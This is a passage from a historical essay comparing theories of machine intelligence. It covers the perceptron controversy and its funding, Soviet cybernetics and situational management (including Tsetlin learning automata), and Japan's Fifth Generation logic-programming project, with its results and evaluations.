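Olazaran explains the defeat with two ideas from the sociology of science. Interpretative flexibility means that researchers can, in principle, always interpret evidence in more than one way. Closure occurs when a scientific community settles on one interpretation and rejects the others. Scientists reach closure partly by winning over allies, including colleagues and funders, and by connecting their claims to successful machines. Dissent becomes harder after closure because newcomers train in the accepted approach and institutions form around it.

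Block agreed with Minsky and Papert about the theorems in *Perceptrons* but disagreed about what they meant. He wrote that perceptron researchers had taken the single-layer network as "a temporary handhold", while Minsky and Papert treated it as the final structure. He argued that the possibilities of more complex networks were still mostly unexplored. By then Widrow's group and SRI had left the field, and Rosenblatt could not raise enough money for a large machine, so few people remained to press the argument.

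Minsky and Papert were aware of the competition for money. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 the perceptron researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" although they seemed to be getting nowhere, and that this was when he and Papert tried to work out what the machines could do. Papert admitted that they were driven partly by seeing money and effort wasted on misleading applications of neural networks, though he said their motives were mostly intellectual. He also wrote that funding encouraged AI researchers to look for one universal mechanism of intelligence, because sponsors wanted to hear that their money would bring benefits beyond the immediate product. He thought this habit made it almost inevitable that researchers would read a study of one kind of network as a judgment on all neural networks.

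The book came too late to cause the defeat. Widrow and SRI had stopped working on neural networks several years earlier, and Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before it appeared. But Minsky had been making similar criticisms at conferences since the late 1950s and in print since 1961, and Olazaran's interviewees confirmed that these criticisms had done damage before 1969.

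Olazaran goes too far when he says that technical superiority can never explain why a controversy closes. He reasons that the controversy itself decides which side is superior, so superiority results from closure and cannot cause it. This rules out a technical explanation before anyone has looked at the evidence. The perceptron researchers could dispute the importance of exclusive-or, but no alliance or grant could have made a single unit compute it. His account is much more convincing on the "intuitive judgement" about perceptrons with several layers, which many researchers treated as established although nobody had proved it.

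### Whether more money would have helped

Marshall Yovits, who managed Rosenblatt's funding at ONR, thought that a larger grant would have achieved little. He told Olazaran that Rosenblatt "lived in the wrong period", before the necessary hardware existed, and that a large machine would have been pointless. Denicoff was more cautious, saying that large sums do not always make the difference. Both had reason to defend their own or their agency's decisions, but the three groups' experience partly supports them. The groups had different sponsors and hardware, and none found a reliable way to train several layers.

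Yovits's point about hardware is weaker for small problems. Papert describes a network from the 1980s that needed 2,232 training steps to learn exclusive-or. Even at 500 operations a step, a computer as fast as the Logic Theorist's JOHNNIAC could have finished in less than two minutes. The groups of the 1960s had access to such machines, or soon would. They lacked a workable training rule such as backpropagation, which the 1980s network used. Dobson and Mosteirin point out that Rosenblatt had sketched a "back-propagating error correction" in 1962, but others did not make the idea practical until the 1980s. Recognising photographs or speech would have required far larger networks, and Yovits may well have been right about those tasks.

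A bigger machine would not have supplied the missing rule, but more researchers might have found it sooner. Money therefore explains how long the defeat lasted better than why it began. Three funded groups worked on the problem until the mid-1960s and failed to solve it. After that, the main US centres of AI research hardly worked on it. In Europe, where ARPA's choices mattered less, research on neural networks stayed relatively strong through the 1970s, although it moved closer to psychology and the study of the brain.

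The field's opinion also changed partly because of a selection effect. Rosenblatt, who had the most trouble raising money, continued to believe in perceptrons. In his last years he was working on one called Tobermory, which was meant to see, hear and speak. He died in a boating accident in 1971. Nilsson moved to symbolic AI but still expected neural networks to be useful one day.

### The absence of rivals as evidence

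Symbolic AI researchers soon began to treat the weakness of neural networks as support for their own theory. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman edited *Computers and Thought*, the most important early collection of AI papers, and left neural networks out. They explained that symbolic programs had made tangible progress, while progress on neural networks was "barely discernible".

In 1975, Newell and Simon counted the lack of specific rival hypotheses as evidence for their physical symbol system hypothesis. Olazaran regards this as a rhetorical tactic that helped make symbolic AI look like the only legitimate approach.

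The argument is sound if many able people have looked hard for an alternative, because their failure to find one is a reason to think that none exists. Newell and Simon also asked for specific hypotheses, and the perceptron researchers had no detailed account of how a network could plan or prove a theorem. But the strength of the argument depends on how thorough the search has been. Suppose, using invented figures, that well-funded researchers have an 80% chance of finding a convincing rival by 1975 if the symbolic hypothesis is false, and no chance if it is true. Finding none is then five times as likely if the hypothesis is true (1 ÷ 0.2), which is fairly strong evidence for it. If only a few isolated researchers are looking, with a 10% chance of finding a rival if the hypothesis is false, finding none is only about 1.1 times as likely if it is true (1 ÷ 0.9), which is almost no evidence.

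The situation in the United States after 1966 was much closer to the second case. ARPA's money had gone mainly to centres that already favoured symbolic approaches, and two of the three main neural network groups had turned to other work. Newell and Simon had spent their careers at RAND and Carnegie, which were both well supported, and could easily have mistaken the shortage of neural network researchers for a lack of ideas in the field.

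## Soviet cybernetics and intelligence as control

The leaders of official AI research in the Soviet Union rejected much of Newell and Simon's account of thought. They denied that a computer could think and wanted AI to help people control large, untidy systems such as seaports, railways and the national economy. Soviet researchers had fewer computers than Americans, which might explain the difference. The difficulty of managing a planned economy might also explain it, as might Marxist or older Russian ideas about the mind.

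### From pseudoscience to official science

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener set it out in a 1948 book. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its last action and uses the measurement to correct the next one. A thermostat does this when it turns off the heating in a warm room.

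The Soviet press began to attack cybernetics in 1950. According to Slava Gerovitch's 2015 article in Nautilus, the journalist Boris Agapov ridiculed Wiener without having read his book, which he knew only from an issue of *Time* magazine. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) quotes a Soviet dictionary of philosophy that still called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience" in 1954. The critics objected to comparisons between people and machines but approved of computers as calculators. *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001) shows that Soviet engineers protected their work by avoiding suspicious words. For example, they usually wrote "storage" where Americans wrote "memory".

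The campaign weakened after Stalin died in 1953. Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, had found a copy of Wiener's book in a secret military library and decided that cybernetics was a serious science. In 1955 he and the mathematicians Aleksei Lyapunov and Sergei Sobolev defended it in a leading philosophy journal. Sobolev had helped build the Soviet atomic bomb, which made the article harder to dismiss. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences, which coordinated most civilian research, set up a Council on Cybernetics under Admiral Aksel Berg.

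Soviet AI did not have an independent council until 1987. *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (Kirtchik, 2023) traces the field's rise through the archives of the Academy of Sciences. In 1973 the Academy created a council on AI inside its Committee on Systems Analysis, and a year later it added an AI section to the Council on Cybernetics. Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general and specialist in automatic control, headed both. In 1986 he told the Academy that AI in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist", while asking it to support the field. The Academy agreed to turn the section into the Council on Artificial Intelligence, which began work the following year.

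### Building the maze before searching it

The programme's main ideas came from another Pospelov, the mathematician Dmitry Pospelov, and from the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin. Pushkin studied railway and airport dispatchers, who have to keep traffic moving even when no existing procedure fits the situation. He thought chess players reasoned in the same way. In the early 1960s, he filmed the eye movements of players looking for a winning combination (Babintseva, 2023, *Rules of creative thinking*). Their eyes kept returning to the pieces that mattered and moving between them. Pushkin concluded that a player first builds a mental model of how the pieces relate to one another, and then considers many possible solutions at once. He thought the Logic Theorist, which tested possible steps in a proof, did not solve problems as people do.

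The films are weak evidence for this conclusion. They show which pieces held a player's attention, but a player who was silently trying out one move after another might look back and forth between the same pieces. Pushkin's better argument was that Newell and Simon had proposed a theory of thought without first doing experiments on thinking. They had asked people to think aloud while solving problems, but he considered this insufficient. Babintseva notes that Simon also applied for a grant to buy an eye-tracking camera, though it is unclear whether he ever used one.

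In their 1972 book *Thinking and Automata*, Pushkin and Dmitry Pospelov criticised what they called the maze model, in which a program chooses at each step from a given set of options. They had in mind the General Problem Solver, Newell and Simon's successor to the Logic Theorist. They argued that most real problems don't come with a set of options, and proposed a machine that would store a model of its surroundings and use it to work out the options for itself. They called it the giromat, after a device in a novel by Stanisław Lem. Their objection applies to the Logic Theorist, because its symbols, axioms and rules all came from *Principia*.

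Dmitry Pospelov turned this idea into a programme he called situational management. Engineers usually control a system by writing equations for it and choosing a quantity to maximise. Pospelov thought this was impossible for a port or a city, because each one is unique, nobody can state its purpose precisely, and it contains people with wills of their own. He wanted the machine to describe the situation in terms close to ordinary language, such as "very far", "quite far" or "neither far nor close" for a distance.

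Suppose, in an invented example, that a ship carrying fruit is approaching a port. The machine's description might contain four statements:

1. The ship's cargo is urgent.
2. Berth 1 is free, but very far from the cold store.
3. Berth 2 is close to the cold store, but occupied.
4. The ship at berth 2 will leave soon.

When an urgent cargo faced a short wait for a better berth, the machine would recognise a familiar type of situation and advise the harbour master to hold the ship. It would need only rough rules about space and time, such as that a berth next to berth 2 is also fairly close to the cold store, rather than a price for every minute and every metre. Pospelov called systems of such rules pseudo-physical logics. He drew on literary scholarship, including Vladimir Propp's analysis of Russian fairy tales, for typical characters and courses of events.

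Researchers tried the approach in management, industry and medical diagnosis, but Kirtchik describes the programme as much more speculative than its American counterparts. Practical success therefore cannot explain why its supporters believed in it.

### Learning from reward and penalty

Dmitry Pospelov also drew on the work of the mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin, who studied very simple learning machines in the 1960s. A Tsetlin automaton repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward or a penalty, which is its only information about its surroundings.

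Suppose that an automaton chooses between actions A and B and has four memory states. In states 1 and 2 it chooses A, and in states 3 and 4 it chooses B. States 1 and 4 represent a firm preference, and states 2 and 3 a weak one. A reward makes a weak preference firm and leaves a firm one unchanged. A penalty moves the automaton one state toward the other action. If it begins in state 3, its first four turns might go as follows:

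1. It chooses B and receives a penalty, so it moves to state 2.
2. It chooses A and receives a reward, so it moves to state 1.
3. It chooses A and receives a penalty, so it moves back to state 2.
4. It still chooses A, receives a reward and returns to state 1.

The third turn shows why memory helps. A single piece of bad luck weakens the preference for A but does not reverse it.

If A brings a penalty 20% of the time and B 60% of the time, the automaton eventually spends 72% of its turns in state 1, 18% in state 2, 6% in state 3 and 4% in state 4, so it chooses A, the better action, 90% of the time. At these shares, it moves between neighbouring states equally often in each direction. For example, it moves from state 2 to state 3 on 18% × 0.2 = 3.6% of turns, and back again on 6% × 0.6 = 3.6%. With one state for each action, it would choose A 75% of the time, and with three, about 97%. As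 the number of states grows, the figure approaches 100%, provided that the better action brings a reward more than half the time. However, a longer memory also makes the automaton slower to adapt if B later becomes the better action.

Tsetlin also studied games in which several automata act at once and each one's reward depends on what the others do. For example, two automata might each send lorries to one of two loading bays and be penalised when the wait is long. Long waits are more common when both choose the same bay, so the automata tend to settle on different ones, although neither can observe the other and no dispatcher directs them.

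Tsetlin and his colleagues concluded that local coordination often works better than central control in a large system. Dmitry Pospelov and Viktor Varshavsky later wrote a popular book on the subject, *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor*. Kirtchik points out that this idea was awkward in a state that directed its economy from the centre.

### Two chess projects and the boundary of AI

Kaissa, the best-known Soviet chess program, became world computer chess champion in 1974. Mikhail Donskoy's group developed it at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow. A search program like Kaissa examines its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on, then scores the resulting positions. It chooses the move that leaves it best off if the opponent replies well. It can also skip many of these moves. If one move keeps the game level and the first reply to another wins the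 program's queen for nothing, the program can reject the second move without examining any more replies.

The leaders of Soviet AI did not count Kaissa as AI, because it was not designed to reason like a human player. They classed it with operations research, the use of mathematics to find efficient decisions. They were much more sympathetic to Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion who had trained as an electrical engineer. Botvinnik tried to write down how a master thinks, and described a master's play as a control system with three levels. Despite government support and the help of several mathematicians, he never completed a competitive program. In 1979 he proposed using his model, Pioneer, to plan repairs at power stations, and later to plan the national economy for periods of 15 and 25 years.

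Botvinnik believed that a chess program should copy an expert. Simon had expected the same in 1957, although he worked in a market economy and had better access to computers, so the belief was not unique to Soviet researchers.

The Institute of Control Sciences also employed Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who studied how a machine can learn general rules from a limited number of examples. Their work later became famous in the West. A rival group there, under Mark Aizerman, also worked on machine learning. Kirtchik found that neither group belonged to the Academy's AI bodies or took part in the international AI congresses held in the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The Academy classified such work as "adaptive systems" or "bionics".

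American intelligence analysts had drawn the boundary of AI differently. The CIA's 1964 report, *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, gives Aizerman's experiments as an example of Soviet AI. In one of his methods, each stored example of a handwritten digit raised that digit's score, and raised it more the closer it was to the new image. The machine chose the digit with the highest score. After ten examples each of five digits, it classified every test image correctly, and with all ten digits it got 85% right.

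Soviet researchers were therefore working on search, statistical learning and situational management at the same time, under the same government and partly in the same institute. Their economy and ideology did not force them all into one theory of machine intelligence. The remaining question is why the people in charge of official AI chose situational management and left out the other approaches.

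This was partly due to competition between disciplines. Systems analysis, economic cybernetics and computer science already claimed the same work, and Germogen Pospelov had to show that AI was different. Focusing on systems that no one could fully describe in equations gave AI its own subject. Official AI was therefore uniform partly because this focus determined which work counted as AI.

### Scarce computers

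Computers were in severely short supply in the Soviet Union in the early 1950s. Gerovitch cites a secret 1952 report that three large digital computers were under construction there. The United States had 11 in operation and 10 more under construction. The armed forces used nearly all the time on the first Soviet machines. In 1955 the Academy opened a computing centre with two large computers. A commission recommended keeping at least 20% of their time for unclassified science, but the centre mostly ignored this. The cosmonaut Georgy Grechko, who used one of the machines, recalled that nuclear scientists had it during the day and rocket designers at night, leaving astronomers perhaps five minutes.

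Some evidence links such shortages to the kind of research people did. Tsetlin's circle gave the cost of computation as one reason nobody could control a large system from the centre. At an international AI conference in Tbilisi in 1975, Soviet papers were more theoretical than American ones. A Soviet participant called the American work utilitarian and lacking theoretical justification, "but effective". Leading Soviet researchers concluded from such meetings that they were behind in money, training and equipment.

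Soviet AI researchers were also few. In 1975 the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 specialists who could lead an AI project. In 1986 Germogen Pospelov estimated that about 250 people worked in the field, while the United States probably had several thousand. The two Soviet figures cover different groups, so they do not show how fast the field grew. Pospelov was asking for a new council at the time and had reason to stress Soviet weakness, but he was probably right about the gap.

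The dates do not support the idea that the theory arose from a shortage of computers. In the 1952 report, Sergei Lebedev and Mstislav Keldysh called for urgent measures to close the computing gap. They also dismissed comparisons between computers and the brain as "totally absurd", to protect their request for more machines from political attack. Pushkin and Dmitry Pospelov worked out their objections to Newell and Simon in the 1960s, when some foreign observers thought the gap was closing. *Andrei Ershov and the Soviet Information Age* (Afinogenov, 2013) quotes American computer scientists who visited Soviet centres in the late 1950s and expected Soviet use of computers to surpass that of the United States. In 1964 the CIA judged that Soviet AI was about as advanced as American work, but its analysts relied mainly on published papers, which reveal little about how many researchers could get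 time on a computer.

Slow machines did not rule out the approaches that official AI rejected, either. In *Programming a computer to play chess*, Adel'son-Vel'skii, Arlazarov and colleagues (1970) describe chess programs that they wrote between 1961 and 1966 for the Soviet M-20. The M-20 carried out about 20,000 operations a second, only slightly more than the JOHNNIAC on which Newell and Simon had developed their theory. One of Aizerman's learning methods needed no more than 3,000 bits of memory. Situational management was hardly a less demanding substitute, since a useful description of a whole port would probably need far more memory than that.

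Peters mentions in passing that Soviet industry cloned the IBM 360 in the 1970s. The clones could run programs written for the original, which should have made it easier to adopt American methods. Dmitry Pospelov's programme nevertheless continued through the 1980s. This is only weak evidence against explaining the programme by the computers available, because it is unclear how many AI researchers used the clones or what American software they had.

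Hardware scarcity has the weakest support of the three explanations. It may help explain why Soviet AI was small and produced more theory than working systems, but not why its leaders were interested in control. It may also seem more convincing than it should because the Soviet Union later collapsed. Tatarchenko, Yermakova and De Mol (2022) warn in *Russian Logics and the Culture of Impossible* that accounts of the late Soviet period focus too much on explaining its end, which encourages the mistaken belief that a planned economy was incompatible with the information age.

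### Marxism and culture

Soviet writers gave two main reasons for denying that machines think. One was that a computer only calculates, while people create. The other was that human thought is a product of society. They argued that people acquire it from earlier generations through language and work, so no brain or machine could have it in isolation.

The science fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov made a related argument in a 1961 story. In a stadium, 1,400 young mathematicians pass ones and zeros to each other according to fixed rules. After several hours they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, although none of them knew what they were doing. The organiser concludes that a machine made of unthinking parts cannot think. The American philosopher John Searle published a very similar argument, the Chinese room, in 1980. Neither argument is quite conclusive, because a brain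 can understand Portuguese even though none of its cells does.

Marxism did not require this conclusion. At a Moscow conference in 1962, attended by about 1,000 specialists, the Ukrainian computer scientist Viktor Glushkov argued that a machine could in principle reproduce any form of human thought. He added that a machine might be cleverer than one person or a group, but not cleverer than human society as a whole. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov held that a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being would also be one, and that materialism offered no sound argument against this. The CIA concluded that official doctrine was "not inhibiting research in this area".

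Gerovitch offers a broader cultural explanation in an essay comparing American and Soviet AI. He argues that Americans associated freedom with choice and so described thinking as choosing between options, while Russian culture valued creativity and had little regard for choice. Babintseva reads the essay as a partly material argument, in which Pushkin's model of thought reflected how little choice Soviet citizens had in politics and the economy. Kirtchik thinks Gerovitch has misidentified the contrast. She argues that when Soviet authors praised creativity, they were contrasting it with a mechanical view of human activity, not with freedom of choice.

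Her criticism is persuasive, because Pushkin complained that the options in a real problem are rarely given in advance. That is a claim about how people solve problems, and it doesn't imply contempt for choosing. Gerovitch's argument is also hard to test, because a culture has so many themes that one of them will usually resemble any given theory.

Kirtchik's own account uses Marxism, among other influences, to explain why Soviet AI concentrated on organisations while Western researchers studied individual reasoning. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, since Pospelov's pseudo-physical logics modelled one person's sense of near and far, and Simon reached his ideas about limited rationality partly by studying organisations. Marxist ideas explain fairly well why Soviet researchers refused to call a computer a thinker, but they explain the interest in control much less well, because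 someone could believe that all thought is social and still write programs that prove theorems.

### A planned economy

The state's need for better management came before the theory. In 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called for extending automation from single machines to whole factories. In 1959 Kitov proposed a national computer network for civilian use, which Peters thinks may have been the first such proposal anywhere. Glushkov later became the main advocate of OGAS, a national automated system for managing the economy, which the government never built as he intended. By 1964, shortly before Dmitry Pospelov began work on situational management, the CIA was reporting that Soviet officials considered decision-making machines essential for running an increasingly complex economy.

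AI researchers also said that this was their purpose. In the 1980s Germogen Pospelov led a project called Granite, which aimed to link the separate management systems of Soviet factories into one network and to coordinate the planning bodies above them. Researchers' statements about their purpose are not wholly reliable, because anyone who wanted the Academy's support had good reason to promise help with the economy. But Pushkin's research on dispatchers is harder to dismiss as a bid for support, because it gave the programme its main example of intelligent behaviour, a person keeping a complicated system running, and Dmitry Pospelov relied on it heavily.

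The habits of control engineering probably mattered too. In *Love-Hate for Man-Machine Metaphors in Soviet Physiology* (2003), Gerovitch quotes the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernshteyn, who observed in 1958 that physiologists "often unwittingly modeled life processes in the image of contemporary engineering achievements". Gigerenzer similarly claims that scientists' tools suggest their theories. Germogen Pospelov specialized in automatic control before he took up AI, and he first became interested in the economy as a place to apply cybernetics.

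The need to manage the economy explains why Soviet researchers studied control, but it is a weaker explanation of the theory they developed. Dmitry Pospelov told central planners that large systems have no precise goal to optimise, and that their parts may coordinate better without a central controller. The planners might have been expected to prefer a system that optimised everything from Moscow, as Glushkov's supporters hoped to do. Pospelov could have learned his view from the failures of central planning, but Tsetlin's mathematics and Pushkin's psychology had already given him reasons to hold it.

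In the late 1980s, as reformers turned from planning to the market to coordinate the economy, Soviet researchers began to describe AI less as a control system and more as a general information technology. This shift is some evidence that the needs of planners had sustained the earlier view. However, the Academy had also just moved AI from cybernetics to its computing division, which gave researchers another reason to describe their work in the language of computer science.

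## Japan's Fifth Generation project and intelligence as logical inference

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would draw logical conclusions from large stores of facts and rules. MITI and the country's computer manufacturers set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to do the research. ICOT could have new machines built to suit its approach, whereas Soviet AI researchers had competed for scarce computer time.

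ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* calls "logical inference using knowledgebases" the central function of future computing. This claim was more modest than Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, because it left open whether all thought is inference. But ICOT built almost everything around inference, from processors to programs for legal reasoning.

### Why MITI chose logic programming

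Japanese manufacturers had long followed American designs, especially IBM's. Koichi Furukawa, one of ICOT's research directors, wrote that by 1979 Japanese computer technology was level with the best abroad, and MITI was considering whether its national projects should move from catching up to riskier original research (reproduced in Kahaner, 1993, *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*). National prestige was also at stake. In a 1982 report, Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist who worked with ICOT, wrote that he expected the project to refute accusations that Japan only exploited imported knowledge (quoted in Shapiro, 1992).

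These pressures do not explain the choice of logic. Between 1979 and 1981 MITI's advisers held well over a hundred meetings and considered inference machines, computers for large databases, powerful workstations, networks of specialised computers and supercomputers for scientific calculation. Japan's strength in hardware would have helped with any of these, and any could have led to original work. Choosing Prolog, the main logic programming language, did set the Japanese apart from American AI researchers, who mostly used LISP. But Prolog was also imported. Alain Colmerauer in France and Robert Kowalski in Britain had developed the ideas behind it in the early 1970s.

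MITI also wanted a new kind of computer because written Japanese uses thousands of characters, which were awkward to enter on the keyboards of the time. A machine that understood ordinary language would have been much easier to use. This was a reason to study language, though not necessarily through logic.

ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, argued in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987) that logic and language have a common internal structure. A grammar may state, for example, that a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase makes a sentence. In Prolog, this becomes a rule that a string of words is a sentence if its first part is a noun phrase and the rest is a verb phrase. The computer analyses a string by trying to prove that it is a sentence. Fuchi conceded that the standard logic of mathematics was too limited for everyday language, but concluded that logicians should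 extend that logic.

Logic also seemed to suit the hardware Japanese firms could make. Seif Haridi and Siwert Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, describe logic programming as the "glue" between programs that use knowledge and machines with many processors. A logical rule does not always specify the order for checking its conditions, so different processors could in principle check them at the same time. Japan's chip industry therefore made Fuchi's idea more attractive to MITI, even if it was not the source of the idea.

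### What one logical inference is

A Prolog program consists of facts and rules. This one has three lines:

1. parent(ann, ben).
2. parent(ben, carla).
3. grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).

The first two lines mean that Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Carla's parent. The third means that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. The capital letters can stand for anyone.

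If a user asks whether Ann is Carla's grandparent, Prolog works backwards from the question, as the Logic Theorist did:

1. It matches the question with the rule, so X is Ann and Z is Carla. It now has to find someone who is Ann's child and Carla's parent.
2. It matches "Ann is a parent of Y" with the first fact, so Y is Ben.
3. It matches "Ben is a parent of Carla" with the second fact. Nothing is left to prove, so the answer is yes.

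Engineers measured a machine's speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS, counting each successful match as one inference. An ordinary workstation of the early 1980s ran at about 100,000 LIPS, and MITI's advisers wanted between 100 million and a billion. The magazine COMPUTE! (1983) explained that a program has to scan its library of rules to find a relevant one, so a machine with a large library needs to make inferences very quickly.

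This gave the project a number for measuring its progress. If intelligence consists largely of drawing conclusions from stored knowledge, a machine that draws them a thousand times faster is closer to intelligence, or can at least handle much harder problems. But the number does not measure whether the conclusions are useful or the rules are true. Speed also helps little when a search grows exponentially, as it did when the Logic Theorist searched for proofs.

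ICOT's own research showed that a better method could make a program much faster without new hardware. Fuchi reports a test of two sentence-analysing programs on a VAX, an ordinary American computer. The older program followed one possible analysis at a time and backed up when it failed, while the newer one pursued the possibilities together. On one sentence, the older program took 112.5 seconds and the newer one 1.75. Over three sentences, the newer program was 30 to 64 times as fast. The programs used different compilers, which may account for some of the difference.

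### Money, machines and a new language

MITI spent about 8 billion yen on the first three years, 22 billion on the next four, and 25 billion on a final stage that it extended from three years to four. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost a total of 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers. Alain Michard, a French computer scientist, reports that ICOT grew from about 40 researchers to about 200, including foreign visitors. Most of the staff were on loan from Japanese manufacturers. The budget was large for a single laboratory but small for the computer industry, where IBM alone spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982.

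ICOT first built the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), a workstation for an extended form of Prolog, and wrote its whole operating system in that language. The first PSI's processor filled more than ten circuit boards, and the second's filled three. In the later Parallel Inference Machines (PIMs), each processor fitted on one board, and hundreds of processors worked together.

Prolog caused trouble once ICOT turned to parallel machines, because it could not describe processes that run at the same time and wait for each other's results. Furukawa called this lack of concurrency a "serious problem". Keith Clark and Steve Gregory in London had already designed a concurrent logic language, and Shapiro had extended their ideas. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, believes that visits by the three of them in 1983 helped persuade ICOT to use such a language, although Furukawa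 had considered one before the project began. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT then designed a simpler one, which became the core of KL1, the language of the parallel machines.

KL1 gave up part of what had made Prolog logical, its automatic search through alternatives. Suppose Ann has two children, Ben and Dora, and only Ben is Carla's parent. If Prolog tries Dora first when proving that Ann is Carla's grandparent, it fails, goes back and tries Ben. When several rules apply in KL1, the machine commits to one and discards the others. If it commits to Dora, it never tries Ben, even though the facts imply that Ann is Carla's grandparent. A programmer who wants to try every possibility must write the search explicitly. In return, the processors do not have to keep track of abandoned choices and undo each other's work.

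In *Middle History of Logic Programming*, Hewitt (2009) disputes Kowalski's view that computation "could be subsumed by deduction", arguing that it is wrong for concurrent systems. If two cash machines request the last 5,000 yen in an account at the same moment, the result depends on which request arrives first, and the program's rules may not determine the order. KL1 was designed for this kind of process. Its success is therefore good evidence that ICOT had found a practical way to program parallel computers, but weaker evidence that intelligence is logical inference.

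### What the machines could do

ICOT reached the lower end of its speed target. *Report on ICOT* (Stickel 1992) reports 100 million inferences per second, and a separate evaluation by Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues gives 150 million. The original plan was for a prototype with a thousand processors, and by 1992 ICOT had about that many spread over several machines.

The clearest success was in mathematics. ICOT's theorem prover, MGTP, solved several open problems. One took three hours on 256 processors, and Stickel estimated that a single processor of the same power would have needed a month. Three hours on 256 processors is 32 days of processor time, so the machine wasted very little of its power. The number of inferences per second was a good measure for this task, because the rules of a mathematical problem are complete and a correct proof needs nothing beyond them.

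ICOT also demonstrated programs for legal reasoning, genetics and circuit design, but Feigenbaum and colleagues note that none of the applications went into regular use. Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, thought the programs were well made but knew of similar experiments on conventional computers, so he could not tell what ICOT's special system had added. Rick Stevens (1992), in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, agreed that one could build a whole computing system on logic programming, but did not think it was so much easier to use that people would immediately abandon conventional systems.

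### How ordinary computers caught up

Stickel explained why special processors lost their advantage. A chip designed for one language can run that language faster than a general-purpose chip, but few people buy it, so each buyer pays a large share of the development cost. A mass-market chip earns enough for its makers to keep improving it, until it becomes competitive even at tasks it is badly suited to. Makers of special computers for LISP had the same problem.

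The evaluators disagreed about whether special hardware was still faster in 1992. Stevens saw no speed advantage in it for knowledge-based systems. Stickel thought that ICOT's processors still ran KL1 faster than standard ones, and that no more suitable machine was on sale yet. Both may have been right, since a program written in another language might have done the same job just as quickly on an ordinary computer. Evan Tick, who had worked at ICOT, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that critics could accuse ICOT of naively trying to leapfrog the simpler and faster microprocessors then reaching the market. He added that Japanese companies had no experience designing microprocessors when the project began.

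The special hardware also kept people from using the software. ICOT offered its programs for free in 1992, but most of them needed a PSI or a PIM. A version of KL1 for Unix, the operating system of most research workstations, was good enough for learning the language but too slow for large programs. MITI therefore paid for a two-year follow-on project to move KL1 and its operating system to ordinary Unix machines. The project's first version of KL1 was about ten times as fast as the old Unix version. A later system, KLIC, translated KL1 programs into C, a standard language on Unix.

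### The programmes launched in reply

The project's announcement alarmed governments and companies abroad. American firms formed a research consortium in Texas, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and the US Defense Department began a large programme on intelligent machines, partly to meet the Japanese challenge. Britain set up the Alvey programme and the European Community set up ESPRIT, which Clark thought would have been smaller or would not have existed without the Japanese project. Colin Garvey's *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation* (2019) notes that many American experts portrayed the project as an economic threat, although it had no plans for commercial products. Their warnings also helped bring money to their own field. Clark believed he owed his professorship at Imperial College London to the new respect for logic programming. Michard recalled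 that policymakers and companies had previously dismissed logic programming and AI as "research toys". In *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92* (1992), Ross Overbeek thought that the size of Japan's commitment had itself raised interest in logic programming. That interest rose as soon as the project began, before ICOT had any results.

### Whether the project failed

Most of the favourable assessments came from people close to the project. Uchida and Fuchi write in *Preface* that they asked foreign researchers who had collaborated with ICOT to evaluate it at a workshop in June 1992. Shapiro, one of those researchers, joked that the "Logic Programming Mafia" had stood up one after another to praise the project and urge MITI's officials to extend it. Insiders, including Fuchi, Furukawa and Ueda, also wrote most of the essays in *The Fifth Generation Project* (Shapiro, Warren and colleagues, 1993).

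The evaluators also had criticisms. Shapiro wrote that ICOT had shown its approach to be practical, but had not shown the "conclusive superiority" that he and other supporters had hoped to see within ten years. Hervé Gallaire wrote in *Report on FGCS Project* that he had never expected the grand plan to succeed, but was disappointed that Japanese manufacturers were not using the technology. These admissions are more credible than the praise because they went against the evaluators' interests.

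Journalists were harsher. The *New York Times* reported in June 1992 that the project was "fizzling to a close" without the technology that Japan's computer industry wanted (Thayer Watkins reprints the story in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). Feigenbaum, who had warned Americans about the project in a 1983 book, was more balanced. He and his colleagues called KL1 an excellent system, but found that the lack of useful applications and the reliance on an unusual language had put off the manufacturers.

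Garvey sees the project as an open, international effort for the public good, and links its reputation for failure to a wider shift from state-funded science to private research. Fuchi's statements at the time partly support this reading. He told *Creative Computing* (1984) that short-term benefits didn't require a national project, because individual companies could provide them. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, also observes that AI insiders have written most of the field's history, usually from an American viewpoint.

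The project's leaders hoped to change the computer industry. In 1987 Fuchi wrote that ICOT's researchers expected the inference machine to replace general-purpose computers, and Shapiro recalled hoping that commercial use would be well under way by 1992. The project failed to meet those hopes, which are a fair standard for judging it. It did much better as basic research. Even its critics accepted that it had trained many engineers, and Stevens thought it had given Japan new standing in computer science.

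The Fifth Generation project was also a poor test of whether intelligence is inference. Stickel remarked that ICOT had failed to solve "the AI problem", but so had everyone else. A logic program cannot reason about information nobody has given it. Faster inference could not supply that knowledge, and Fuchi himself listed acquiring it in large amounts as an unsolved problem.

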